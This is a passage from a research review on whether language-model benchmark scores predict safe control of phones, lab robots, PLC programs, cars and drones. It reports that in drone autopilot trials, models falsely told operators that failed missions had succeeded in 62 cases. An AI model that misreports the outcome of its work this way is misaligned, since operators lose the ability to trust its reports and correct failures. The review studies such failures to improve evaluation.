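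That weak correlation depends heavily on one model. AutoGLM 9B, by far the least skilled, took a relevant action in only 28.5% of cases, and two-thirds of those actions were safe. Among the other seven agents, the correlation is about 0.71 when recalculated from the published scores, so general skill was a fairly good guide to safe choices, with clear exceptions. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same general score, but 31% of MobileAgent's relevant actions were safe, compared with 88% of Claude's.

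AutoGLM also shows how a weak model can look safe. It took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases because it usually did nothing relevant. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 cases, the average rate of unsafe actions across the models tested fell from 13.0% to 4.1% because the models could no longer find the buttons. A resource-saving method that damages a model could lower its count of harmful actions in the same way. Doing nothing relevant on a payment page moves no money, but a car that fails to brake or a drone that fails to turn back keeps moving and may cause harm.

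### Multiple-choice tests about safety and drones

A test closer to the intended use should be a better guide to safe action than MMLU. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) examined how much better, using 164 laboratory tasks photographed through the cameras of a robot at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Models answered multiple-choice questions about these scenes. In a separate open-ended test, the models had to list the hazards, explain the risk and write a plan. For the most dangerous tasks, they were supposed to refuse. The overall safety score averages several measures from the open-ended test, some of them judged by GPT-4o.

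The models scored 32% lower on average on the open-ended test than on the multiple-choice questions. People with laboratory training scored 87.3% and 92.0%, so the format alone doesn't account for the models' drop. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2% on multiple choice, but their safety scores were 41.7% and 51.2%. A small Qwen model scored 72.2% on multiple choice, only a point below Claude, but it underestimated the risk in 73% of the moderate- and high-risk tasks, compared with 26% for Claude.

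Across the models in Sun and colleagues' published table, the rank correlation between multiple-choice accuracy and the score for safety in the laboratory is about 0.8, so the multiple-choice test puts models in roughly the right order. Their description of multiple-choice accuracy as a poor predictor of laboratory safety is therefore too strong. A developer could reasonably use the test to choose candidates for further testing, but its scores do not measure a model's level of safety: a score of 73% does not mean that the model handles 73% of hazards properly.

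*UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025) applies the multiple-choice format to drones. Language models generated 50,000 flight scenarios, with details such as weather, battery capacity and no-fly boundaries, and one question for each. The questions fall into ten types, from aerodynamics to ethics. Of the 32 models tested, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters did best, averaging about 84%. It answered 97.0% of the questions on sensors and the environment correctly, but only 71.5% of those on managing energy.

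This breakdown is more useful to a drone operator than a single MMLU score. But each question has at most 28 words and a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. Suppose a question gives the remaining charge, the headwind and the distance home, and "return now" is one of four options. A model that picks it has shown that it can weigh those facts once someone has selected them. In flight, the model would have to notice the falling charge among many other readings, identify returning as an option without a list to choose from, and send a command that the autopilot accepts, all before the battery became too low. UAVBench measures none of this, because it includes no real or simulated flights.

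Some scores in Ferrag and colleagues' test may not measure knowledge of drones. Each answer was limited to 16 tokens, and one model scored 0% on aerodynamics, far below chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Most likely, some models started to explain their answer and ran out of tokens before giving a letter.

### Why good scores may not carry over

Five differences between general tests and physical control could explain these gaps, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. All the studies compare different models. A quantised model shares its training with the original, so its test score and behaviour might change together more closely than they do across models.

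The best-supported explanation is that knowledge tests measure only part of what safe control requires. They test whether a model can find a correct answer, but safe control also requires it to notice dangers that nobody has mentioned. In DESPITE, tasks that needed longer plans were much harder for models to plan, but the added length barely affected whether they avoided danger. When the safe plan needed extra actions, models failed to avoid danger more often, although their ability to reach the goal hardly changed. Planning and avoiding danger are therefore affected by different features of a task, but the results from LABSHIELD and the phone agents show that the two abilities are related.

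The studies above don't test how a model's mistakes affect its later commands, or whether it can correct them. DESPITE takes a whole plan at once, and Tang and colleagues score a single action. A wrong command, unlike a wrong exam answer, changes the situation in which the model must choose its next one. If a mission needs 20 commands, each is right 96% of the time, and no error can be undone, only 44% of missions succeed (0.96²⁰). However, a model that sees the result of a mistake may correct it.

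*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports two results for the model on ARC-AGI-3, where it must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. It scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. The software around a model can evidently have a large effect on results in tasks with many steps, and a score for the model alone leaves that out. Game results are only a hint of how this applies to machinery, and direct evidence has to come from closed-loop tests such as PLCWorld for industrial plant, DrivingBench for cars and MissionBench for drones.

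None of these studies scores how long a model takes to respond. *SAFEMIND* (2025), another benchmark for robot planners, includes instructions with time limits, such as pouring oil into a pan within two steps of switching on the stove, but it counts steps, so a model that thinks for a minute between them is not penalized. These studies therefore don't show whether deadlines reduce safety, but the concern is serious because the safest planners in DESPITE were models that reason at length. A small model that produces 6.3 tokens a second on a Jetson board would need more than two and a half minutes to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Shortening the reasoning to save tokens could remove part of what made a model safe, and a test of short factual answers might not reveal the loss.

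MMLU and UAVBench count every wrong answer the same. DESPITE separates plans that fail from plans that work but cause harm, which an ordinary success rate would not do. But it still counts leaving a knife near a child and a delivery robot interrupting a church service as one failure each. LABSHIELD goes further by reporting separately how often a model underestimates the more serious risks. No study here weights errors by the injury or damage they would cause, so it is unknown how much such weights would change the ranking of models.

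Scoring rules can also reward useless behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of other agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, a higher score than five of the 21 models they tested. An output gate that withholds everything could score well for the same reason. Claude Fable 5's two GPQA scores raise the related problem of how to score a refusal. A refusal loses a mark in an exam, but its effect when a model is controlling a drone depends on whether a safe fallback is ready.

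Exam questions are short, clean and complete, but the inputs to a control system often aren't. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of clutter by adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 DESPITE tasks. Safety fell by an average of 18.6 points across seven models. GPT-5 mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its safety intention dropped by 24.4 points, a decline that a check on task success would have missed. When working from images in LABSHIELD, models often overlooked transparent glassware, and lower resolution made them miss small hazard symbols. *SAFEMIND* pairs the same instruction with two pictures, for example "turn on the microwave" with the microwave empty and with a cat inside, because the words alone don't reveal the danger.

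These experiments test differences in input for household, laboratory and similar robots. They don't cover ladder logic, flight telemetry or lists of moving vehicles, and a model's tolerance of kitchen clutter may be a poor predictor of its tolerance of a noisy pressure sensor.

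## Running model-written PLC programs against simulated plant

Engineers can test a PLC program more directly than they can test the model that wrote it, because the program is finished before it reaches the plant. The result depends heavily on the kind of check.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of a gripper that must secure a workpiece before a lift raises it. A generated program signals the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then starts the lift. Suppose the gripper needs between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close, as in one of the paper's tasks, and the program waits 0.15 seconds. The program works if the gripper closes in 0.12 seconds, but if it takes 0.18 seconds, the lift rises without the workpiece.

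### Compilation

A compiler checks that a program follows the rules of its language, such as that every variable has a declared type. It would accept the gripper program. Language models once struggled even to write programs that compile, partly because each vendor has its own dialect of Structured Text, the main textual PLC language. In the tests for *AutoPLC* (2024), programs from Claude 3.5 compiled in only 27% of tasks on Siemens's platform and 58% on CODESYS, another widely used platform. With AutoPLC, which gives the model vendor-specific examples and returns the compiler's errors to it, programs compiled in more than 90% of tasks on both.

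Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, measured how often a program that compiles also behaves correctly. They ran eight models on the 301 tasks in their benchmark, CycleBench, using each model alone and inside adaptations of three published code-writing workflows. Across the 9,632 outcomes, 83.99% of programs compiled and 72.07% behaved correctly, so about one in seven of the programs that compiled was wrong. When GPT-5.5 was used without a workflow, 96.7% of its programs compiled and 84.4% behaved correctly.

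Ranking methods by compilation rate can also put them in the wrong order. One workflow had the highest compilation rate (90.5%) but produced correct programs less often than another workflow (74.4% against 76.3%). The gap between valid and correct code also appears beyond PLC programming. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven mostly small or open models on 18 specialised languages, including Structured Text. On average, 31.4% of the outputs were valid code and 11.6% did what the task required.

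### Proving properties of a program

Model checking can prove that a program never breaks a stated rule. For the solvent tank described earlier, the rule might be that the inlet valve is closed at the end of every scan in which the high-level sensor is on.

1. A tool translates the program into a mathematical model, whose state consists of the values of all the program's variables.
2. The model checker searches all the states that any sequence of inputs could produce.
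3. It either proves that the rule always holds or returns a sequence of inputs that breaks it. Sometimes it runs out of time and does neither.

Ordinary tests cannot cover every possible input sequence. A program with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 input combinations in each scan, and about 10⁶⁰ sequences over 20 scans.

A model checker can reveal an error only if the error violates the rule being checked. The gripper program satisfies the rule "never start the lift before telling the gripper to close", so a model checker would prove that rule and miss the error. It would find a counterexample to the rule "never start the lift unless the sensor reports that the gripper is holding the workpiece".

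The translation must also be faithful, and the checker needs some assumption about the inputs. A common choice is to let every input take any value at any time, with no model of the plant. A proof that the program never does something forbidden is then very strong, because it covers every possible sequence of inputs, and a real plant can produce only some of them. But it doesn't show that the program will finish its job, since a program can avoid every forbidden action while waiting for a signal the plant never sends.

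The first systems to combine language models with model checking for PLC programming date from 2024. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) had a language model write a design, then the code, and fix errors found by a compiler and the model checker nuXmv. This raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%, and the team ran some of the programs on a small manufacturing testbed. But nuXmv checked the language model's description of the design, so it could miss mistakes made when turning the design into code. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) checked the code itself. With GPT-4o, it passed 68% of its easy tasks and 42.3% of its medium ones, according to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026). The benchmark had only 23 tasks, and AutoPLC later reached 78% on it.

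*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the robot maker KUKA has built into its engineering software. The system accepts a program only after it has been reviewed against the specification, compiled successfully and run in a live test, and any later edit cancels the earlier results. Development time reportedly fell by 45% in KUKA's internal projects, but this figure measures productivity, not safety.

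Tu and colleagues tested SemaPLC on 117 tasks from an enlarged Agents4PLC benchmark and used model checking to decide whether each program passed. PLC engineers first audited the benchmark and found defects in the checks for 43 of the tasks. Some rules contained wrong constants or contradicted each other, and some were true of any program. After repairs to 53 tasks, SemaPLC passed 72.6% of tasks on average across seven models, compared with 63.9% for the best competing system.

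A program passed if the checker proved at least 80% of its rules, so it could still break up to one rule in five. That threshold may be reasonable for comparing models, but each rule for a safety function may guard against a different accident.

The checker also often failed to determine whether a program met a rule. In a separate set of 1,293 programs, it settled 76% of the rules for programs without timers or decimal numbers, but none of the 174 rules for the 32 programs with a standard on-delay timer. Many interlocks depend on such timers, so for now engineers who use these tools have to check much of that logic by running it.

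### Comparing outputs after every scan

CycleBench runs each generated program next to a hidden reference program. Both receive the same inputs on the same simulated clock, and the generated program passes only if all its outputs match the reference's after every scan.

One task is to program a shift register, a row of four bits whose values move along one place at each step. Engineers use such registers to track items on a conveyor. The reference program updates the bits from the far end, so that each bit takes its neighbour's old value. GPT-4o's program started at the near end, copying the new input into the first bit, then the first bit into the second, and so on, which put the new value into all four bits.

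| Scan | Instruction | Reference program | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set all bits to 1 | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift, with a 0 entering | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset all bits to 0 | 0000 | 0000 |

The faulty program compiles and finishes with the right outputs. But if the bits recorded which conveyor stations held an item, the program would have lost track of three items at scan 12.

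Chen and colleagues rechecked 157 failures from five models, using fewer of the scans, to see how often sparser checks miss such errors.

| Scans compared | Failures missed, of 157 |
|---|---|
| Every second scan | 11 |
| Every fifth scan | 34 |
| Every tenth scan | 47 |
| Last scan only | 98 |

Checking every fifth scan missed 19 to 44 failures, depending on which scan the check started with. In 144 of the 157 failures, the outputs went wrong and later matched the reference again.

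A wrong output that lasts for one scan may not matter. One program called a timer before giving it the latest reading from a motion sensor, so a light came on one scan late, which nobody would notice. But a false pulse of the same length could start a motor that then keeps running. CycleBench counts both as failures, so its pass rate doesn't measure safety.

The tasks are also small, with a median of 29 lines of reference code. Models working alone passed 87% of the tasks with up to 20 lines and 49% of those with more than 80. Programs for whole plants are usually much longer than 80 lines.

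A match with the reference also shows agreement only on the tested inputs. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) asked Claude to reconstruct 47 PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs, and 43 reconstructions matched the recordings exactly. On inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, average agreement fell to 83% of scans, and agreement for one pulse generator that had seemed perfect fell to 13%. When Claude retried 31 of the imperfect reconstructions with one recording of rare behaviour added, agreement on new inputs of this kind rose from 80% to 98%. The original programs broke two of the 275 rules that their own authors had written, so an exact copy would break those two rules as well.

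The inputs in CycleBench follow a script and do not respond to the program's outputs. A scripted gripper sensor would report a grip even if the lift had already left without the workpiece. Requiring outputs to match the reference exactly could also reject a sound program. If the reference starts the lift as soon as the sensor reports a grip, a program that always waits 0.25 seconds first would not match, even though it lifts the workpiece safely every time.

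### Adding the plant

Kim and colleagues judge a program by what happens to the equipment. PLCWorld is a closed-loop test with a simulated plant. Each scan has three steps:

1. (Cₜ₊₁, Yₜ) = Exec(Cₜ, Xₜ). The program takes the sensor readings X and its stored values C, and computes the outputs Y.
2. Pₜ₊₁ = F(Pₜ, Yₜ, θₜ). The plant state P, which includes the position of each device and what is holding each workpiece, moves on by one scan. The term θ stands for outside conditions, such as a new request.
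3. Xₜ₊₁ = H(Pₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁). The new plant state determines the next sensor readings.

In this loop, a gripper that needs 0.18 seconds to close is still open when the fixed wait ends, so the workpiece stays where it was and the task fails.

The benchmark has 100 tasks in moving equipment and handling materials. Each task has several conditions, such as a slower device or a different starting position, for a total of 473 cases. The tasks are invented, but they follow patterns found in 2,201 industrial project files and documents. To test the scoring, Kim and colleagues ran correct programs in all 473 cases, and all passed. They also ran 542 deliberately faulty programs, and each triggered the rule meant to catch it.

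PLCWorld reports separate scores for task success and safety violations, because a program can complete its task unsafely or fail without causing harm. Task success means the plant reaches the required state by the deadline and in the required order. A safety violation is any breach of a stated constraint, such as running a device without its interlock.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of the easy cases, 84.09% of the medium ones and 24.51% of the hard ones. Easy tasks involve one function, and medium tasks involve several functions of one job. In hard tasks, independent jobs compete for the same equipment, for example when two requests need the same shuttle. In the hard tasks involving moving equipment, 65% of the runs of GPT-5.5's programs violated a safety constraint.

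Sharing equipment may not be the only cause, since the hard tasks on moving equipment also have more signals, averaging 128 compared with 9 in the easy ones. Allowing twice as long to finish raised no model's success rate by more than 1.4 percentage points, so lack of time explains very little. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

Kim and colleagues define the Execution Gap as the share of cases that fail or violate a safety constraint, among the cases whose program had passed an earlier check:

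Execution Gap = accepted cases with a task failure, a safety violation or both ÷ all accepted cases

Each model attempted every task three times, giving 1,419 cases per model. For GPT-5.5, 1,393 cases passed the earlier check. Of these, 289 failed without violating a constraint, 215 failed and violated one, and 16 succeeded but violated one. The gap is therefore 520 ÷ 1,393, or 37.3%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

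| Model | Cases accepted, of 1,419 | Execution Gap | Safety violations, share of accepted cases | Success without violation, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,393 | 37.3% | 16.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,170 | 30.7% | 14.9% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,028 | 33.2% | 21.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,299 | 49.5% | 26.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 924 | 46.9% | 27.1% | 34.6% |
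| GPT-4o | 219 | 87.7% | 26.5% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has a smaller gap than GPT-5.5 but fewer clean successes, because more of its programs failed the earlier check. That check only confirms that a program has the right structure and uses the declared signals properly, so the gap doesn't show how often formally verified programs fail. But using a real compiler made little difference. When GPT-5.5 worked within AutoPLC's workflow, it produced a program that compiled in CODESYS in 452 cases, and 179 of those (40%) still ended in a failure or a violation.

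### Why verification workflows gave no consistent gain

Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 inside adapted versions of four workflows. It succeeded in 61.1% of cases on its own, 63.0% with AutoPLC, 57.9% with LLM4PLC, 55.4% with SemaPLC and 52.9% with Agents4PLC. None of these differences is statistically clear. Agents4PLC and SemaPLC did somewhat worse than the average of three solo runs.

One likely reason is that GPT-5.5 makes few of the errors that these workflows are good at fixing. Tu and colleagues scored how closely programs matched the correct outputs when run inside a larger plant project. Averaged over seven models, SemaPLC led the best rival by 20.8 points, but with GPT-5.5 it led by only 1.8. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained much more from the checks. Its score rose from 23.1 without them to 43.7 with specification review and compilation, and to 54.1 with live test runs as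 well.

Most of the formal checks in PLCWorld also did not finish within the 120-second limit. Agents4PLC's checks timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks. LLM4PLC's timed out on 63 and crashed on 23, and the checker accepted only one design.

When Agents4PLC's checker reached a verdict, it did little to predict how the program would perform on the simulated plant. Programs that the checker proved to meet all their rules succeeded in 37 of 40 cases (92%), and programs that it found in breach of a rule succeeded in 49 of 53 (also 92%). Neither group violated a safety constraint. The groups are small and had different tasks, but the success rate of the programs found in breach suggests that many of the rules, which a language model had written, were wrong.

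SemaPLC's own checks predicted success better for isolated code than for whole tasks. Chen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o on CycleBench, where it works as an output gate. It accepted 75 of 301 programs (25%), and six of those were wrong. In PLCWorld, with GPT-5.5, it accepted the programs for 89 of 100 tasks, but those programs succeeded in only 58% of their cases and violated a safety constraint in 20%. The two tests used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

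### When the code and its checks share a mistake

In one PLCWorld task, a gripper has to place a workpiece on a receiver. Sensor X22 turns on when the receiver has the workpiece. GPT-5.5, working inside Agents4PLC, wrote a program that treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. But X22 could turn on only after the gripper had opened, so in all three test conditions the gripper held the workpiece until time ran out.

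The model's rules for the checker contained the same misreading. They required X22 to be on whenever the gripper opened, and the program satisfied them. The proof was correct, but it allowed X22 to turn on at any moment and did not represent the receiver.

This mistake was harmless because the machine only stopped, but the same kind of mistake at the solvent tank could be dangerous. Designers often wire a high-level switch so that its signal is on in normal operation and goes off when the liquid is too high, because a broken wire then has the same effect as a full tank. A language model that assumed the opposite could write a program that opens the inlet valve when the tank is full, and a rule that requires this. The model checker would then prove that the program obeys the rule.

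Chen and colleagues tried to limit this problem with a method called CycleGen. The model first writes tests from the specification, then writes five programs without access to those tests. It has one chance to repair each program that fails to compile, and CycleGen picks the one that does best on the tests. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%, but more than half of the gain came from having five attempts and taking the first that compiled. The method used about nine times as many tokens.

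Separating the tests from the code doesn't remove a misunderstanding that affects both. In a sample of 138 usable test suites, only 75 fully accepted the correct reference program. Even so, the method could help plants that don't let their data leave the site. Qwen3.6-27B, which the team ran locally, rose from 69.8% to 82.7%, close to the 84.4% that GPT-5.5 reached in a single attempt.

A better safeguard against such shared mistakes is to have someone who knows the wiring write the rules without seeing the code. The process for reaching a SIL already includes this kind of independent review. The review takes time, though, and the audit of the Agents4PLC benchmark shows that rules need checking as much as code does.

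### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody has compared PLCWorld's simulated plant with measurements from physical equipment. The simulation models how long devices take to respond and what is holding each workpiece, but not contact forces or bending, so it can't show a workpiece slipping out of a weak grip. The test conditions vary the starting state, device speed and external requests, but don't include a stuck sensor or a broken wire, which are among the faults that safety functions have to handle. A violation also counts only if it breaks a constraint that someone wrote down beforehand.

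The software that runs the programs is less of a concern. Kim and colleagues repeated 5,570 cases with an independent compiler and got the same verdicts on success and safety every time. But that compiler rejected 979 of the 2,200 saved programs, and commercial controllers use their own dialects. Both PLCWorld and CycleBench also use a simulated clock, so neither shows whether a program would finish its scan before a real controller's watchdog stopped it.

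PLCWorld tests each program under only about five conditions. If those were a random sample of what the plant could do, five clean runs would show with 95% confidence only that the program fails in fewer than 45% of conditions. Five conditions per program are enough to compare models over 100 tasks, but far too few to approve a single program. An engineer with a simulator of the actual plant could run one program through thousands of conditions overnight, then repeat the critical ones with the real controller connected.

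## Trials of language models flying drones and driving cars

Engineers can examine a PLC program before it runs, but a model that steers a vehicle generates each command while the vehicle is moving. So they have to test the model by letting it drive or fly, either in a simulator or in a real vehicle.

### General-purpose models in a real car

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four general-purpose models drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla through a 127-metre cone course in an empty car park. The course had one left turn, two right turns and a marked finish zone. An aftermarket driving computer on the windscreen supplied camera images and carried out the models' commands.

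A model could request new images, issue a motion command or stop the car. Each motion command set a direction, a steering percentage, a speed and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The car followed the command until a new one replaced it, and braked if the time ran out first. It could therefore keep moving while the model generated its next command. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous conversation and reviewed its mistakes after each failure. A safety driver kept a foot over the brake.

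| Model | Progress, attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median time to produce a motion command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

Astra reached the finish zone 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command. Ramabadran and colleagues expect a person would take well under a minute.

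Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first corner. The models detected both lines of cones but misjudged which side of a diagonal line the lane was on. Sol, for example, treated a cone's colour as a marker of its side. The two failed attempts that got furthest ended because the model committed to a plan too early. Astra straightened and sped up before leaving enough room for the next right turn, and its full-lock steering command came too late.

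Old images made such mistakes worse. Fable's best attempt ended with a far too gentle turn, which it ordered 20 seconds after its last image of the course. Grok sent the last command of its second attempt 17 seconds after its last image, and the car rolled 7.4 metres in that time.

Astra and Fable improved between attempts. Astra planned to take shorter steps at 0.5–0.8 m/s and did so, and it looked at the course 33 times instead of 13. Sol and Grok also described their mistakes accurately but then repeated them. Grok planned to replace each command before it expired but never did so in its next attempt. A model's correct description of an error is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid the error next time.

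The eleven attempts are limited evidence because they come from only four conversations, one per model. Astra succeeded in its one conversation, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true chance of finishing as low as 5%. The progress scores also depend on how far the car may stray from the centre line. With a limit of 3 metres instead of 4, Astra's first attempt would score 17%. The car itself contributed to the failures, since it could not turn more tightly than a radius of about 16 metres and sometimes exceeded the requested speed.

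There were no collisions, but the safety driver ended all ten failed attempts by braking. The published distances add up to 427 metres, so the driver had to brake about once every 43 metres. It is not known how many of the ten attempts would have ended in a crash without the braking.

### Distance travelled while the model computes

A vehicle that travels at speed v, waits T seconds for a command to brake and then slows at a rate a needs a total distance of

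vT + v² ÷ 2a.

The table uses Astra's median of 4.9 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The last column replaces the 4.9 seconds with 1 second, roughly the reaction time of an alert driver.

| Speed | Travelled in 4.9 s | Braking distance | Total | Total with a 1-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) | 4.9 m | 0.1 m | 5 m | 1.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 41 m | 5 m | 46 m | 13 m |
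| 50 km/h | 68 m | 14 m | 82 m | 28 m |
| 100 km/h | 136 m | 55 m | 191 m | 83 m |

The calculation for walking pace roughly matches the trial, in which the car moved a median of about 4 metres between Astra's last image and its next command. At 50 km/h, the car would travel almost five times as far during the computation as during braking.

The same formula gives a speed limit. If the road is visibly clear for 40 metres, a driver with a 1-second delay can stop in time from 64 km/h. With Astra's delay, the limit is 27 km/h, and with Fable's it is about 6 km/h. The models' limits are generous because they use the median delay, and half of a model's commands take longer. A safety claim would have to use the slowest response time, and a cloud service may have no guaranteed maximum.

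In the car park, a late command usually left the car braking or standing still. In 48 of the 53 cases where one motion command followed another, the earlier one had already expired. A car on a motorway can't stop every few seconds to wait for instructions. A separate emergency brake could react much faster than the model, but the safety claim would then depend on the brake.

Drones can also travel while waiting for a model's output. Ramos Silva and Burke measured median delays of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per model turn. At 20 m/s, the power-line drone from the SORA example would fly 12 to 62 metres in that time. A quadcopter can hover while it waits, but only if it has already received a command to do so.

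### Drone missions from a single instruction

MissionBench, the simulated drone benchmark in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, tests whether models can carry out a whole mission without flight training. A model might be told to read a car's number plate, inspect a burning ship, drop a package beside a tent or follow a road. At each step, it receives up to three recent camera images and chooses one movement and its size, such as 20 metres forward. It can make up to 20 moves, or 50 for a patrol. The main results cover 30 of the benchmark's 120 missions. Each of 22 models flew these 30 missions three times.

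| Pilot | Missions completed | Moves with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini Robotics 1.6 | 32.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 26.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| People using the models' interface | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| People using a keyboard | 84.4% | 0.0% |

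The two best models completed almost the same share of missions, but one collided about 40 times as often. A collision doesn't end a mission, so a flight that hits a tree can still count as a success. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about ten moves per mission, which works out to roughly one move with a collision every two or three missions.

Larger models usually completed more missions. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the success rate rose from zero at 2 billion parameters to 10% at 27 billion, and average progress towards the target rose from 18% to 53%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than the larger Opus 4.6, and the newer Qwen 3.6 completed fewer missions than Qwen 3.5 at 27 billion parameters. Collisions showed no trend with size. The Qwen 3.5 models with 2, 4 and 27 billion parameters had none, while the one with 9 billion collided in 6.2% of its moves.

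The benchmark also tested perception alone by having the models locate the target in a single picture. Scores on this test correlated only moderately (0.46) with progress on the missions. Some models flew to the right place but misread what was there, others declared the mission complete far too early, and GPT-5.4 most often drifted around until it ran out of moves.

Thirty missions are too few to distinguish the leading models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points between runs. The human figures come from five people. Newer models are now available and would probably score higher.

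The paper's warning about deployment would still apply to them. The simulation has no sensor noise or moving obstacles, and most of the models need a cloud connection, which adds delay and can fail. The benchmark limits the number of moves but not the time they take, so it doesn't penalize slow models. The paper also raises the concern that as general models get better at flying without special training, people may put them on real drones before anyone has tested them for it.

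### Drone missions through an autopilot

Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated flights succeeded much more often, mainly because the models had less to do. In routine missions, such as flying a 60-metre square, the model received its position as numbers, with no camera involved, and the autopilot flew the drone. Eight of 11 models passed at least 90% of these missions on ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot. The team re-flew some failed trials after fixing faults in its own server, so some of these rates are probably a little high.

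Timing was a serious weakness. One mission required the model to hover for about ten seconds before landing, and only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that. A language model has no clock and can only let time pass by making further calls. If passing had also required an accurate hover time, only one of the 11 models would have reached 90% on ArduPilot.

Another mission was to fly the drone to a point 50 km away, outside its permitted zone. The model declined in 48 of 110 trials, and the server's boundary check rejected the command in the other 62, so no aircraft left the zone. When models flew the same mission through a different server without this check, the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30 trials. By the 3/n rule, 62 rejections without a miss show only that the check fails less than about once in 20 attempts. A better reason to trust the check is that engineers can directly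 verify its short, conventional code.

Of the 1,037 scored trials, including 27 on real aircraft, 124 failed. In half of those failures (62), the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded, once while the drone was 1,209 metres from its launch point. In 23 cases, a server message had contributed to the mistake, usually because a movement function returned "success" when it accepted a command, before the drone had moved.

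A script with no language model passed all eight of the fixed missions it flew on ArduPilot, with exact timing and faster than the language models. The models were useful when the task was not fixed in advance. They succeeded in 37 of 51 trials that required them to find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores for trained models

Developers can also train a model specifically to fly or drive. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) reports that a drone model trained to follow spoken-style directions reached its goal in 83.7% of 521 test episodes, compared with 45.3% for the best rival system. The trained model had collisions in 13.2% of episodes.

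Closed-loop tests like this are slow, so developers often begin with an open-loop test. They give the model a recorded scene and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took, without carrying out the plan. The usual measure is the average distance between the two paths.

Suppose a planner steers 0.2 metres too far left every second. In an open-loop test, each new scene starts from the human driver's position, so the planner's error never exceeds 0.2 metres and it scores very well. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and the car is 2 metres off course after ten seconds. A second planner leaves a metre more room than the human driver did when passing a parked van. Its open-loop error is five times as large as the first planner's, but it drives safely.

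*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why the two kinds of score disagree. Other cars in a recording don't react to what the model does, and an open-loop test leaves out the controller that turns the planned path into steering and braking. In one earlier experiment, a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and nothing about the road, matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset.

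Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores for purpose-built driving networks in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Their closed-loop measure was the Driving Score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. For seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and Driving Score, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving. Recalculating it from their table gives −0.14, and either figure is too weak to be useful.

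A better open-loop test did much better. NAVSIM checks each planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, while the other traffic follows the recording. Across eight planners, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score. These are the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Driving Score | Place in NAVSIM | Place in closed loop |
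|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 1 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 3 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 | 5 | 4 |

SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight systems in NAVSIM but fell to fifth place in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the scoring rules for this comparison count slow driving separately.

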